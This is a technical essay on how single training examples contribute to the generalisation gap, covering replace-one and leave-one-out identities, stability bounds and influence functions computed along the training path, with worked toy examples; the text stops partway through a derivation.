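# Leave-one-out influence on the generalisation gap, and influence functions computed along the training path

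## The question and the terms it needs

A machine-learning model learns from a finite set of examples, the training set, and usually does better on those examples than on new ones of the same kind. The generalisation gap is the difference between its average error on new examples and its average error on the training set. Most of learning theory treats the gap as a single number for the whole training set, but we can also ask how much each training example contributes to it. A clear photograph of a cat, one among thousands like it, probably contributes almost nothing, because a model retrained without it would still classify it correctly. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" probably contributes more. A model that reproduces that label has most likely memorised it, and a model trained without the photograph would answer "cat", which counts as an error against that label.

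Training again with one example changed gives the question a meaning, but it leaves open what counts as a change, where to measure the effect, and what happens during the second training run.

### Training, loss and the gap

The training set is $S=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$, where each example $z_i=(x_i,y_i)$ pairs an input with the desired output. The examples are drawn independently from one distribution $\mathcal D$. The model maps an input $x$ to an output $f(w,x)$, where $w$ is the list of its adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss $\ell(w,z)$ measures the error on a single example; a common choice for numerical outputs is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(f(w,x)-y)^2$. The training loss is the average over the training set, $L_S(w)=\frac1n\sum_i \ell(w,z_i)$. The population risk $R(w)$ is the expected loss on a new example from $\mathcal D$. Since $\mathcal D$ is unknown, practitioners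 estimate $R$ by the test loss, the average loss on examples they kept out of training. We minimise the training loss but want the population risk to be small, a difficulty Isola (2024) describes in *NN Generalization*, a lecture for MIT's deep learning course.

Let $w_T(S)$ stand for the weights after training on $S$ for a time $T$ from a fixed starting point $w_0$. The generalisation gap is then

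$$\gamma(S)=R(w_T(S))-L_S(w_T(S)).$$

The generalisation gap depends on which examples are drawn into $S$, and it can be negative for a lucky draw. The exact results in this subject concern the gap's average over draws, $\mathbb E[\gamma(S)]$, not the gap of the one model a practitioner has.

Training lowers $L_S$ by moving the weights repeatedly a short way downhill. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which training becomes a differential equation:

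$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\nabla L_S(w).$$

When each step uses the whole training set, a fixed start and a given training set lead to one result. In practice, people use minibatch training, where each step uses the average gradient of a small random subset of $b$ examples. The result then also depends on the order of the subsets, so "the model without example $i$" is no longer a single model. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) therefore separates an example's effect within one particular sequence of batches from its average effect over many runs. The same randomness makes retraining an imperfect way to judge attribution methods. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) raises this point against methods supported mainly by their agreement with retraining.

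Three matrices describe how training changes a model. The Jacobian $J_i(w)=\partial f(w,x_i)/\partial w$ measures how the output at example $i$ responds to a small change in each weight, and $J_S$ stacks the Jacobians of all the training examples. The Hessian $H(w)=\nabla^2L_S(w)$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss, which measure its curvature. The tangent kernel has entries $K_{ij}(w)=J_i(w)J_j(w)^\top$. Up to the step size and the slope of the loss at $j$, $K_{ij}$ is how much a gradient step on example $j$ changes the output at example $i$, so a large entry means that fitting one example also has a large effect on the output at the other. $K_{SS}$ is the whole matrix on the training set, and $K_{QS}$ pairs another set of points $Q$ with the training examples.

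All three change as the weights change, but much of the cleanest theory about the kernel assumes a network so wide that its kernel stays at its initial value. The forum post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* points out that such a network behaves as though it were doing linear regression with one feature per parameter, that it learns no new features, and that real networks of modest width outperform it.

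### Removing, replacing and down-weighting

A very small model can show that "without this example" has several meanings. Suppose the model outputs the same number $w$ for every input, the loss is half the squared error, and the training values are 2, 4 and 9. Gradient flow converges to their mean, 5. Every Jacobian, the Hessian and every entry of the kernel equal 1, so a step towards any one value shifts the output by the same amount for every input. The table shows how three operations on the example 9 affect the fitted value and the loss on that example.

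| Operation on the example 9 | Fitted value | Loss on 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 |
| Remove it | 3 | 18 |
| Replace it with a fresh draw, say 6 | 4 | 12.5 |
| Reduce its weight by a tenth | 4.86 | 8.56 |

Removal, or leave-one-out, means retraining on the other $n-1$ examples, written $S_{-i}$. Replace-one means exchanging $z_i$ for an independent draw $z_i'$ from $\mathcal D$ and retraining on the resulting set, $S^{(i)}$. The training set keeps its size, but the outcome depends on the draw. If the new example had been 12 instead of 6, the fitted value would have gone up. The last operation leaves the example in place and multiplies its loss by $1-\lambda$ for a small $\lambda$. This factor is an "example weight", which is unrelated to the model's weights $w$.

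Removing an example is the same as down-weighting it with $\lambda=1$. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, use this to estimate the effect of removal. They compute the effect of an infinitesimal change in the example's weight and extrapolate linearly to full removal. In the small model, the fitted value initially falls at a rate of $4/3$ per unit of $\lambda$, so the linear estimate is a drop of 1.33, while the actual drop is 2. The error is this large because there are only three examples. For the mean of $n$ numbers, the estimate is $(n-1)/n$ times the actual change, so the error is only 0.1% at $n=1000$. For a neural network, more examples are not guaranteed to make the error small.

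Whether an example is removed or replaced determines which statements are exact. Removal compares a model trained on $n$ examples with one trained on $n-1$, while replacement compares two models trained on $n$ examples each. Because the training sets in a replacement are the same size, a short symmetry argument shows that the expected gap exactly equals the average replace-one effect. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) observe in *Stability and Generalization* that if removing an example never changes the loss at any point by more than $\beta$, then replacing one never changes it by more than $2\beta$, because the two training sets in a replacement share the same $n-1$ remaining examples.

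The link with the gap holds only if the fresh draw is random. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes an experiment with some non-random replacements. It fine-tunes a small open language model on 64,000 examples, selects 1,600 of them and retrains separately after deleting them, doubling their weight in the loss, rewriting their answers as refusals, or rewriting their answers as compliant ones. Comparing these runs separates the choice of examples from the choice of what to do to them. But a hand-picked refusal is not a draw from $\mathcal D$, so its effect does not directly measure generalisation.

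Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested whether these choices matter once a training set is large and every calculation is exact. They used a regularised logistic regression, which has a single minimum and allows exact calculation, trained to classify small images of clothing. They ranked training examples by their effect on the loss at a chosen query. The ranking from exact removal differed from the rankings produced by increasing an example's weight by various amounts. Rankings also differed when only the second round of training changed. The effect of one further gradient step on an example was nearly uncorrelated with the effect, to first order, of re-optimising the model fully. They conclude that an influence score has no definite meaning until one has fixed the behaviour under study, the intervention and the training process that follows it. For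 the generalisation gap, the behaviour is the loss on the example itself, the intervention is replacement by a fresh draw, and the process is retraining from the same start for the same time.

### An example's effect on itself and on others

Removing the 9 from the small training set raises the loss on 9 by 10. It also lowers the loss on 2 by 4, from 4.5 to 0.5, and leaves the loss on 4 unchanged, since 5 and 3 are equally far from 4. The change in loss on 9 is the example's self-influence, its effect on the model's loss on that same example. The others are effects on the rest of the data, and they can have either sign.

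For small changes of weight, these effects form a square table. Let $\mathcal I_{ij}$ be the rate at which the loss on example $i$ changes as we start to reduce the weight of example $j$; the self-influences are on the diagonal. Reducing the weight of the 9 gives rates of $-4$ at 2, $-4/3$ at 4 and $+16/3$ at 9 itself. These add up to zero because the model is at the minimum of the training loss, where a small change in its parameters leaves the average loss unchanged to first order. An example's effects therefore sum to zero over the training set, however strongly the model has memorised it. The diagonal entries measure memorisation by comparing the loss on an example when it is in the training set with the loss when it is not.

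Off-diagonal effects, and effects on points outside the training set, matter instead for tracing a particular output back to the data behind it. Bousquet and Elisseeff define one stability measure as the average change in loss at a fresh point after a training point is removed, and a separate "pointwise" variant as the change in loss at the removed point.

It often helps to follow the output first and the loss afterwards. The prediction displacement is the change in the model's output at a training example when that example is removed or replaced and the model is retrained from the same start. For replacement,

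$$\Delta_i=f(w_T(S^{(i)}),x_i)-f(w_T(S),x_i).$$

In the table, the displacement is $-1$ for the exchange of 9 for 6. The displacement and the original output determine the change in loss.

### Where the subject comes from

The oldest source of these ideas is regression diagnostics, which checks whether any data points have too much effect on a fitted line. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit. It combines the point's scaled residual with the variances of the residuals and of the fitted values.

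Algorithmic stability developed at about the same time. According to Bousquet and Elisseeff, Rogers and Wagner showed in 1978 that the variance of the leave-one-out error can be bounded by how much the learned function changes when one point is removed. This approach was attractive because it depends on what an algorithm does with its data, not on how many functions it could produce, so it covered nearest-neighbour rules, for which counting arguments fail. Bousquet and Elisseeff derived general bounds from the idea, and a lemma in their paper already expresses the expected generalisation gap as the effect of replacing one training point.

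Data attribution for neural networks is the youngest of the three. Koh and Liang adopted the influence function from statistics, which estimates an example's effect from gradients and the inverse Hessian at the model's final parameters. We call this the endpoint influence function. Its usual justification requires the model to have reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, a condition deep networks seldom meet. Later work differentiates through training itself. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) treats a dataset as a list of example weights, with zero for exclusion, and describes a method that computes the exact derivative with respect to those weights by working backwards through the actual training run. The path derivative is the first-order effect of slightly reducing an example's weight throughout training, computed along the actual run.

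Stability theory had linked leave-one-out changes to the gap, and attribution research had ways to follow single examples through training. Yang and Chaudhari (2025) combined much of this work in *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning*. They approximated the expected gap by the leave-one-out change in loss, averaged over the training set, and derived a differential equation for how this average grows during training. Their opening example shows why one might prefer such a calculation to a general bound. Only two data points exist, with orthogonal inputs, and the training set consists of $n$ draws from them. The true gap shrinks like $2^{-n}$, in line with the chance that one of the two is never drawn, whereas the standard techniques they cite give bounds that shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ or $1/n$.

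A year later Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, tied the gap explicitly to influence functions. Their main tool is the transfer operator $\mathsf G_{Q,S}(T)$, an integral over training. It takes the initial gradient of the training loss with respect to the training outputs and returns the total change in the model's output at the points $Q$. Litman and Guo claim that when $Q is a single training example and the integral covers the whole of training, the operator gives the displacement that controls that example's contribution to the gap, and that averaging over the examples recovers the expected gap exactly. They present this as a generalisation of classical influence functions, which linearise around the final weights and ignore the path taken to reach them, whereas the integral follows that path and stays exact even when the tangent kernel changes substantially.

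## Why the gap is an average of single-example effects

The single-example effects average to the expected gap for a reason that has nothing to do with the transfer operator, or with neural networks. It is enough to exchange the names of two examples. Litman and Guo state the result as a theorem on self-influence:

$$\mathbb E[\gamma(S)]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[\ell(w_T(S^{(i)}),z_i)-\ell(w_T(S),z_i)\big].$$

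Each term on the right is the loss on $z_i$ after its replacement, minus the loss on it before.

### The proof and its assumptions

The original model has not seen the fresh draw $z_i'$, so

$$\mathbb E[R(w_T(S))]=\mathbb E[\ell(w_T(S),z_i')].$$

Now exchange $z_i$ and $z_i'$. The training set $S$ becomes $S^{(i)}$, and the unseen example becomes $z_i$. All $n+1$ examples are independent draws from one distribution, so the exchange leaves the expectation unchanged:

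$$\mathbb E[\ell(w_T(S),z_i')]=\mathbb E[\ell(w_T(S^{(i)}),z_i)].$$

The retrained model is independent of $z_i$, just as the original model is independent of a future example. This is true for every $i$, so the expected risk is the average of the right-hand side over $i$. The expected training loss is by definition the average of $\mathbb E[\ell(w_T(S),z_i)]$ over $i$, and subtracting it from the expected risk gives the identity. Applying the exchange to the training loss instead gives a second version, with both losses measured at the fresh draw $z_i'$. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) derives both versions in a few lines.

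We can check the identity on Yang and Chaudhari's two-point problem, where each training example is A or B with equal probability. Suppose the model has zero loss on any point it has trained on and a loss of 1 on any point it has never seen. The gap is zero unless all $n$ examples coincide, in which case half of all future examples are new to the model and the gap is $1/2$. This happens with probability $2\cdot2^{-n}$, so the expected gap is $2^{-n}$. On the other side of the identity, replacing $z_i$ raises the loss on it from 0 to 1 only if the other $n-1$ examples and the replacement are all the opposite point. Each of these $n$ draws is the opposite point with probability $1/2$, so the expected increase is also $2^{-n}$.

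The proof assumes only that the losses have finite expectations and that the $n+1$ examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws guarantee this. The loss need not be convex, the model need not be differentiable, and training need not reach a minimum or use gradients. The loss in the identity can also differ from the training loss. Litman and Guo state the theorem for a separate test loss, so it covers the gap in classification error for a network trained on a smoother loss. They use their other assumptions, such as smooth outputs and gradient flow, to calculate the effects.

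The same argument holds when training is random. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) includes the learner's random seed and averages over it. The original run and the retraining do not have to share a seed, because the identity subtracts one expectation from another, and each depends on only one run. A shared seed matters when we compare a single pair of runs, because a different starting point could easily have more effect than one example.

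Examples in real datasets are often not independent. If a dataset contains $n/2$ independent photographs, each stored twice, a model that memorises the labels will still reproduce a photograph's label after one copy is replaced. Every replace-one effect can then be zero while the gap is large. Replacing both copies together restores the identity, because the pairs are independent. The identity also requires retraining to repeat every step that used the training data. If a researcher chose the learning rate by looking at $S$, then $w_T(S^{(i)})$ is the model trained after making that choice again on $S^{(i)}$.

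### Stability theory bounds what the identity averages

This part of the 2026 result was already known. The lemma in Bousquet and Elisseeff is the version measured at the fresh draw, and for methods that ignore the order of the examples it holds for each $i$ separately, without averaging. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the average replace-one effect "average stability" and states as a proposition that it equals the expected gap. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), also has a section on average stability. Litman and Guo add a way of writing each effect in terms of the course of training.

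Stability theory mostly used the identity as a first step towards a bound. The average depends on the unknown distribution $\mathcal D$, so proofs about an algorithm usually replace it with a larger quantity that can be bounded. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* bounds the average by its largest term, and the expected gap by the largest absolute change in loss over all replacements and all test points. Bousquet and Elisseeff's "uniform stability" limits the effect of removing any training example to $\beta$, which makes the expected gap at most $2\beta$.

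Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, applied this idea to stochastic gradient descent with one randomly chosen example per step. They consider two training sets that differ in one example, make the same random choices in both runs, and follow the distance between the two sets of weights. With probability $1-1/n$, a step uses an example that both training sets contain. If the loss is convex and smooth and the step is small enough, such a step cannot move the runs further apart. With probability $1/n$, the step uses the example that differs, and the distance grows by at most $2\alpha_tL$, where $\alpha_t$ is the step size and $L$ is the largest possible length of a gradient. Adding this up over $T$ steps bounds the expected distance in weights. Multiplying by $L$ turns it into a bound on the change in loss from one replacement:

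$$\varepsilon\le\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_t.$$

The bound grows with training time, which explains the first half of the paper's title. For $L=1$, a fixed step size of 0.001 and ten passes over the data, it equals 0.02 for any training set size. If the loss also has curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction, steps on the examples that both runs share bring their parameters closer together, and the bound becomes $2L^2/(\mu n)$ regardless of training time.

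Without convexity, steps on shared examples can also increase the distance between the runs. Hardt and colleagues therefore use the fact that the runs are identical until the differing example first comes up, which usually takes a while. They also require the step size at step $t$ to be at most $c/t$. For losses between 0 and 1, their bound after $T$ steps is of order $T^{1-1/(sc+1)}/n$, where $s$ is the largest possible curvature. If $sc$ is large, this is close to $T/n$, which is uninformative after a single pass through the data because it has reached 1.

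Litman and Guo object that such bounds need global constants like $L$, which are unavailable for nonconvex losses. That is a fair objection for neural networks, but a worst-case bound can be much larger than the average even when every constant is known. In the two-point problem, if the training set has nineteen As and one B, replacing the B with an A raises the loss on B from 0 to 1. No valid worst-case bound can therefore be lower than 1, although the expected gap for 20 examples is about one in a million. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that if the loss counts classification errors, the uniform stability constant can only be 0 or 1, and 0 means that the algorithm always returns the same function.

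In return, uniform stability gives a guarantee about the training set one actually has. For a loss between 0 and $M$, Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(w_T(S))\le L_S(w_T(S))+2\beta+(4n\beta+M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $n=10{,}000$, $\beta=1/n$ and $M=1$, the expected gap is at most 0.0002, but the bound that holds for 95% of training sets is about 0.061, roughly 300 times as large. A weaker result uses the average absolute replace-one effect instead of the worst case. It bounds the mean square of the realised gap by $M^2/2n$ plus $3M$ times that average. If the average is 0.01, the expected gap is at most 0.01, but the root-mean-square gap could be as large as 0.17.

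### Removing an example is not the same as replacing it

The identity involves replacing an example, but much of the literature uses "leave-one-out" for both replacement and removal. *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond* (2022) defines "leave-one-out" samples by replacing an old example with a new one. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) uses the same term for an estimator that averages over replacements. Litman and Guo introduce their theorem by asking how each training point would have responded to "its own removal", although the theorem itself replaces the point. In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (2010), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues warn that the many definitions of stability are not always comparable, and they list removal versus replacement as one of the differences.

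If we remove $z_i$, it is new to a model trained on the other $n-1$ examples. The expected loss on it is therefore the risk of a learner with $n-1$ examples. Write $\bar R_n$ for the expected risk after training on $n$ examples. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[\ell(w_T(S_{-i}),z_i)-\ell(w_T(S),z_i)\big]=\mathbb E[\gamma(S)]+(\bar R_{n-1}-\bar R_n).$$

The last bracket is the amount by which one more example lowers the risk. Bousquet and Elisseeff include this correction in the same lemma, and Litman and Guo extend the fact behind it to held-out groups of any size. In their version, the average loss on $k$ held-out examples has the same expectation as the risk of a learner trained on the other $n-k$.

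In the two-point problem, the correction is not negligible even for large $n$. The expected risk is $2^{-n}$ with $n$ examples and $2^{-(n-1)}$ with one fewer, so the average removal effect is exactly twice the gap at every $n$, even though both shrink quickly.

The correction can also be negative. An example is a linear regression on 20 independent Gaussian inputs, where the outputs are pure noise with variance 1. The loss is the squared error, and training starts from zero weights and runs to convergence. Standard least-squares formulas give the expected values below.

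| Examples | Training loss | Risk | Risk with one fewer example | Gap | Average removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 19 | 9.5 | 19 | 9.5 |
| 23 | 0.13 | 11 | 21 | 10.87 | 20.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.02043 | 1.02045 | 0.04043 | 0.04045 |

With 18 examples, the model fits all the noise exactly and has only a few more weights than it needs to do so. An extra example therefore makes its predictions worse, and the removal effect is only half the gap. With 23 examples, one more example improves the predictions a lot, and the removal effect is nearly twice the gap. At 1,000 examples, the two agree to within 0.05%. Yang and Chaudhari's approximation of the gap by removal effects is therefore safe when one more example changes the risk by much less than the gap. This is probably usual for a large training set, though their two-point problem is an exception.

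Removal is the better choice for estimating the risk itself. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training input. If no two training inputs coincide, each is its own closest neighbour, so the training error is zero and useless as an estimate of the risk. The leave-one-out error is still informative. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023) notes that it is a provably accurate estimate of the expected prediction error for nearest neighbours and for bagging, which averages models trained on random subsamples.

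### "Exact" refers to an average over training sets

Litman and Guo's theorem has an expectation on both sides. Without the expectations, the two sides can be entirely different for a particular training set, although they write in their main text that averaging over the examples "recovers the gap exactly".

With ten examples, the two-point problem has 1,024 equally likely training sets. In two of them, all the examples are the same and the gap is $1/2$, but replacing any one example has no effect on its loss because nine copies remain. In another twenty, one example differs from the other nine. The gap is zero in these sets because they contain both points, but replacing the odd example with a fresh draw removes its point from the training set half the time, so the effects average $1/20$ over the ten examples. In the remaining sets, the gap and the effects are all zero. No training set has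 both a non-zero gap and a non-zero effect, but each side of the identity averages $1/1024$ over all the sets.

For any training set, the gap minus the average replace-one effect is

$$R(w_T(S))-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{z_i'}\big[\ell(w_T(S^{(i)}),z_i)\big],$$

where the expectation is over the fresh draw only. The identity makes the mean of this difference zero but does not limit its size. Uniform stability does not settle the matter directly either. As *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* shows, it keeps the average loss after replacement close to the training loss on every dataset. How close either of them is to the true risk is a further question, which requires an argument about how much these quantities vary between datasets.

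### An example's contribution depends on its content

If the training method does not depend on the order of the examples, all $n$ expected terms in the identity are equal, and each equals the expected gap. The same holds for minibatch training in a random order, once we average over the order. Only a method that depends on the order can have unequal terms. For instance, if a learner memorises the first example and ignores the others, the first term is $n$ times the expected gap and the rest are zero.

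To tell examples apart, we have to fix what the example is. For an order-ignoring method, define

$$c(z)=\mathbb E\big[\ell(w_T(S^{(i)}),z_i)-\ell(w_T(S),z_i)\,\big|\,z_i=z\big],$$

the average effect of replacing an example with content $z$ when the other examples and the replacement are random. The average of $c(z)$ over $\mathcal D$ is the expected gap. With this definition it makes sense to say that a mislabelled photograph contributes more than a clear one.

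Suppose that no two inputs are alike and that each label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model memorises its training labels and predicts 0 for any other input. It makes no errors in training and is wrong on half of all new examples, so its gap is $1/2$ for every training set. Replacing a training example labelled 1 raises the error on it from 0 to 1, while replacing one labelled 0 leaves the error at 0 because the model still predicts 0. So $c(z)$ is 0 for half of all examples and 1 for the other half, and its average is the gap. But if 60 out of 100 training labels are 1, the effects in that training set average 0.6 while its gap is still 0.5.

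Dividing the realised gap among the examples is a different task, because the shares must add up for the training set at hand. A trivial division gives example $i$ the amount $R(w_T(S))-\ell(w_T(S),z_i)$, and these amounts average to $\gamma(S)$ by definition. However, they involve no retraining and measure only how far the example's loss lies below the risk. In the coin-flip problem every example gets $1/2$, including those the model would have got right without training on them. A clear photograph of a cat would also get a large share, even if removing it changed nothing.

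The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result, does take retraining into account. To apply it, we add the examples to an empty training set one at a time in a random order, retrain after each addition, and record how much $R(w)-L_S(w)$ changes, where $L_S$ is always the loss on the full set $S$. Each example's share is its average change over all orders. The shares add up to the realised gap minus the untrained model's gap, and the untrained model's gap is zero on average. This method requires training on subsets of every size, so an example's share combines its effect on a nearly complete training set with its effect as one of the first few examples.

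## The displacement written as an integral over training

The averaged identity gives the sum of the replace-one effects, but no way to calculate any single one. Litman and Guo calculate each effect by following the model's outputs through training. They write the final output as the initial output plus an integral over the training run. The displacement is the difference between these expressions for the two training sets.

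### One run

Let $u(t)$ be the list of the model's outputs on the $n$ training examples at time $t$. The training loss depends on the weights only through these outputs, so we can write it as $\Phi_S(u)$. We call its gradient with respect to the outputs, $g(t)=\nabla\Phi_S(u(t))$, the output gradient. For half the squared error, its entries are $g_j=(u_j-y_j)/n$.

Under gradient flow the weights move with velocity $-J_S^\top g$. Multiplying this velocity by a Jacobian gives the speed of an output, so the training outputs and the outputs $U_Q$ at any other points $Q$ obey

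$$\frac{du}{dt}=-K_{SS}\,g,\qquad \frac{dU_Q}{dt}=-K_{QS}\,g.$$

Let $B$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $\Phi_S$ with respect to the outputs. For half the squared error it is the identity divided by $n$. The output gradient changes at the rate $B\,du/dt$, so

$$\frac{dg}{dt}=-B(t)K_{SS}(t)\,g(t).$$

Training as a whole is not linear, because $B$ and $K_{SS}$ depend on the weights, which depend on $g$. But once the run is over, we know $B(t)$ and $K_{SS}(t)$ at every moment, and with these as given the equation is linear in $g$. A matrix $P(t)$, the propagator, therefore turns the initial output gradient into the later one: $g(t)=P(t)g(0)$. It starts as the identity and obeys the same equation as $g$. Putting this into the equation for $U_Q$ and integrating gives

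$$U_Q(T)=U_Q(0)-\mathsf G_{Q,S}\,g(0),\qquad \mathsf G_{Q,S}=\int_0^T K_{QS}(t)P(t)\,dt.$$

This integral is the transfer operator. The derivation does not assume a constant kernel. A constant kernel only simplifies the propagator, which for squared error becomes the matrix exponential $e^{-tK_{SS}/n}$. Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, points out that no such formula holds in general, because the matrices $BK_{SS}$ at different times need not commute.

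The three-number model, with training values 2, 4 and 9, is a simple example of the calculation. If $w$ starts at 0, the initial output gradient $g(0)$ is $(-\tfrac23,-\tfrac43,-3)$. Every kernel entry is 1, and the transfer operator adds up the entries of $g(0)$ and multiplies the sum by $1-e^{-T}$. The sum is $-5$, so the output is $5(1-e^{-T})$, which approaches the mean, 5, as $T$ grows.

### Two runs

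Now train again from the same starting weights with $z_i$ replaced. The initial output at $x_i$ is the same in both runs and cancels when we subtract. Writing $\mathsf G_{i,S}$ for the transfer operator with $x_i$ as the only query point, the displacement is

$$\Delta_i=\mathsf G_{i,S}\,g_S(0)-\mathsf G_{i,S^{(i)}}\,g_{S^{(i)}}(0).$$

If we replace the 9 with a 6, the new initial gradient adds up to $-4$, and after long training $\Delta_i=-5+4=-1$. The same formula applies to removal if we replace $S^{(i)}$ with $S_{-i}$.

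The change in loss follows from the displacement by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $\ell_i(v)$ be the loss on $z_i$ when the model outputs $v$, and let $v_i$ be the original model's output at $x_i$. Then

$$\ell_i(v_i+\Delta_i)-\ell_i(v_i)=\int_0^1 \ell_i'(v_i+\theta\Delta_i)\,\Delta_i\,d\theta.$$

For half the squared error, the integral equals $e_i\Delta_i+\tfrac12\Delta_i^2$, where $e_i=v_i-y_i$ is the original error. With $e_i=-4$ and $\Delta_i=-1$, the integral is 4.5, so the loss on the 9 rises from 8 to 12.5. If the model fits the example exactly, $e_i$ is zero and the effect is $\tfrac12\Delta_i^2$. An estimate that keeps only the term linear in $\Delta_i$ would then be zero, however large the displacement.

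### A changed gradient and a changed operator

A replacement changes the displacement formula in two places, the initial gradient and the transfer operator. Litman and Guo separate the two. Both runs start from the same weights and share $n-1$ examples, so their initial gradients differ only in entry $i$. Call the difference $\delta_i$, the old entry minus the new one, and let $\mathsf G_{i,S}^{(i)}$ be the part of the operator that acts on this entry. Adding and subtracting $\mathsf G_{i,S}\,g_{S^{(i)}}(0)$ gives

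$$\Delta_i=\mathsf G_{i,S}^{(i)}\,\delta_i+\big(\mathsf G_{i,S}-\mathsf G_{i,S^{(i)}}\big)\,g_{S^{(i)}}(0).$$

The gradient part, $\mathsf G_{i,S}^{(i)}\delta_i$, is what the displacement would be if the new example changed the initial gradient but not the operator. The operator part is the rest of the displacement.

The operator part is zero if the kernel is fixed, the loss is the squared error and only the label changes. Nothing in the operator then depends on the label. Using the closed form that Amir gives for a fixed kernel, adjusted for a loss that averages over $n$ examples, we get

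$$\Delta_i=\big[I-e^{-TK_{SS}/n}\big]_{ii}\,(y_i'-y_i).$$

The factor in brackets lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of a label change that appears in the model's output at the same point. For the three-number model it tends to $1/3$, so lowering a label by 3 lowers the output by 1. If the kernel is positive definite, the share tends to 1 with long training, and the model reproduces any label it is trained on.

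All three conditions matter. With the logistic loss, $B$ depends on the outputs, so changing a label changes $B$ during training even if the kernel is fixed. In a network that learns features, changing a label also changes the kernel. Replacing an example with a fresh draw from $\mathcal D$ usually changes the input as well as the label, which changes the kernel's entries even in linear regression.

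The linear model $f(w,x)=wx$, with $w$ starting at 0, reaches a slope of 2.6 after long training on the examples $(1,1)$ and $(2,6)$. Replacing $(2,6)$ with $(1,3)$ gives a slope of 2, so the output at $x=2$ falls from 5.2 to 4 and the displacement is $-1.2$. The gradient part is $-2.4$, twice the actual displacement, and the operator part is $+1.2$.

These sizes depend partly on how we do the bookkeeping. We could equally apply the new run's operator to $\delta_i$ and the difference between the operators to the old gradient. Litman and Guo also give a split based on the cumulative dissipation matrix

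$$W_S=\int_0^T P(t)^\top K_{SS}(t)P(t)\,dt,$$

for which $g(0)^\top W_S\,g(0)$ is the total fall in training loss. They define $\zeta_S=W_S^{1/2}g_S(0)$, whose squared length is that fall, and a matrix $C_{i,S}$ that converts it into movement of the output at $x_i$, so that $\mathsf G_{i,S}\,g_S(0)=C_{i,S}\,\zeta_S$. The displacement becomes

$$\Delta_i=C_{i,S}(\zeta_S-\zeta_{S^{(i)}})+(C_{i,S}-C_{i,S^{(i)}})\,\zeta_{S^{(i)}}.$$

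They read the term with $\zeta_S-\zeta_{S^{(i)}}$ as a change in what the model learned, and the other term as a change in the channel connecting that to point $i$. For the linear example, the three splits give different parts but the same total.

| Split | Gradient or content part | Operator or channel part | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old operator applied to the gradient change | −2.4 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
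| New operator applied to the gradient change | −3.0 | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| Content and channel | −2.8 | 1.6 | −1.2 |

Retraining can confirm the total displacement but not the individual terms it is split into. A statement such as "most of this example's effect comes from the changed operator" therefore means little unless it also specifies which split was used.

### The transfer operator is not a sensitivity

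The operator multiplies each entry of $g(0)$ by a number and adds the results, but each product can differ from that example's influence. In the three-number model, the products contribute $\tfrac23$, $\tfrac43$ and 3 to the final output of 5. Removing the 9 lowers the output by 2, not 3, because the two remaining examples each have a weight of one half in the training loss instead of one third, so their contributions grow to 1 and 2.

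A changing kernel causes a further problem, because the transfer operator is then specific to the run that produced it. For example, suppose a model with output $w^x$ starts at $w=1$ and trains on a single example with input 2 and label 4. Training raises $w$ to 2, and the kernel at the training example, $(2w)^2$, rises from 4 to 16. The output at $x=1$ is $w$, which rises by 1. Since $g(0)=1-4=-3$, the transfer operator for this query is $1/3$.

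If the label had been 9, the initial gradient would be $-8$. Applying the old operator to it gives an output of $1+8/3$, or about 3.67, but retraining gives 3. The old operator gives the wrong output because the kernel would have changed differently during training with the new label.

Leaving out the operator part of the split makes the answer a third too large however small the label change, because the operator part shrinks in proportion to the gradient part. For example, raising the label from 4 to 4.01 raises the retrained output by 0.0025, but the old operator gives 0.0033. Amir notes that the propagator describes how output gradients evolve along one fixed run, and is not in general a derivative of the training process. A true derivative must also include the effect of the weights on the Jacobians. The path derivative includes this effect through the full Hessian, which contains second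 derivatives of the model's outputs, while the propagator contains only first derivatives.

### Three different integrals

Litman and Guo's account of influence uses three integrals, and only one of them follows the course of training.

| Variable | From | To | Points in between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time $t$ | Initial model | Final model of the same run | Models that occur during the run | Change in output during one run |
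| Position $\theta$ between two predictions | Original prediction at $x_i$ | Prediction after retraining | Numbers on a straight line | Change in the loss on $z_i$ |
| Reduction $\lambda$ in an example's weight | Model trained with full weight on $z_i$ | Model trained with no weight on $z_i$ | Final models of separate runs | Effect of removing $z_i$ |

Computing the integral over $\theta$ requires only the loss function and the predictions at the two endpoints, so no model has to produce the predictions in between.

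The integral over $\lambda$ needs far more. Let $q_i(\lambda)$ be the final loss on $z_i$ when training multiplies that example's loss by $1-\lambda$. If $q_i$ is smooth enough, Taylor's theorem gives

$$q_i(1)-q_i(0)=q_i'(0)+\int_0^1(1-\lambda)\,q_i''(\lambda)\,d\lambda.$$

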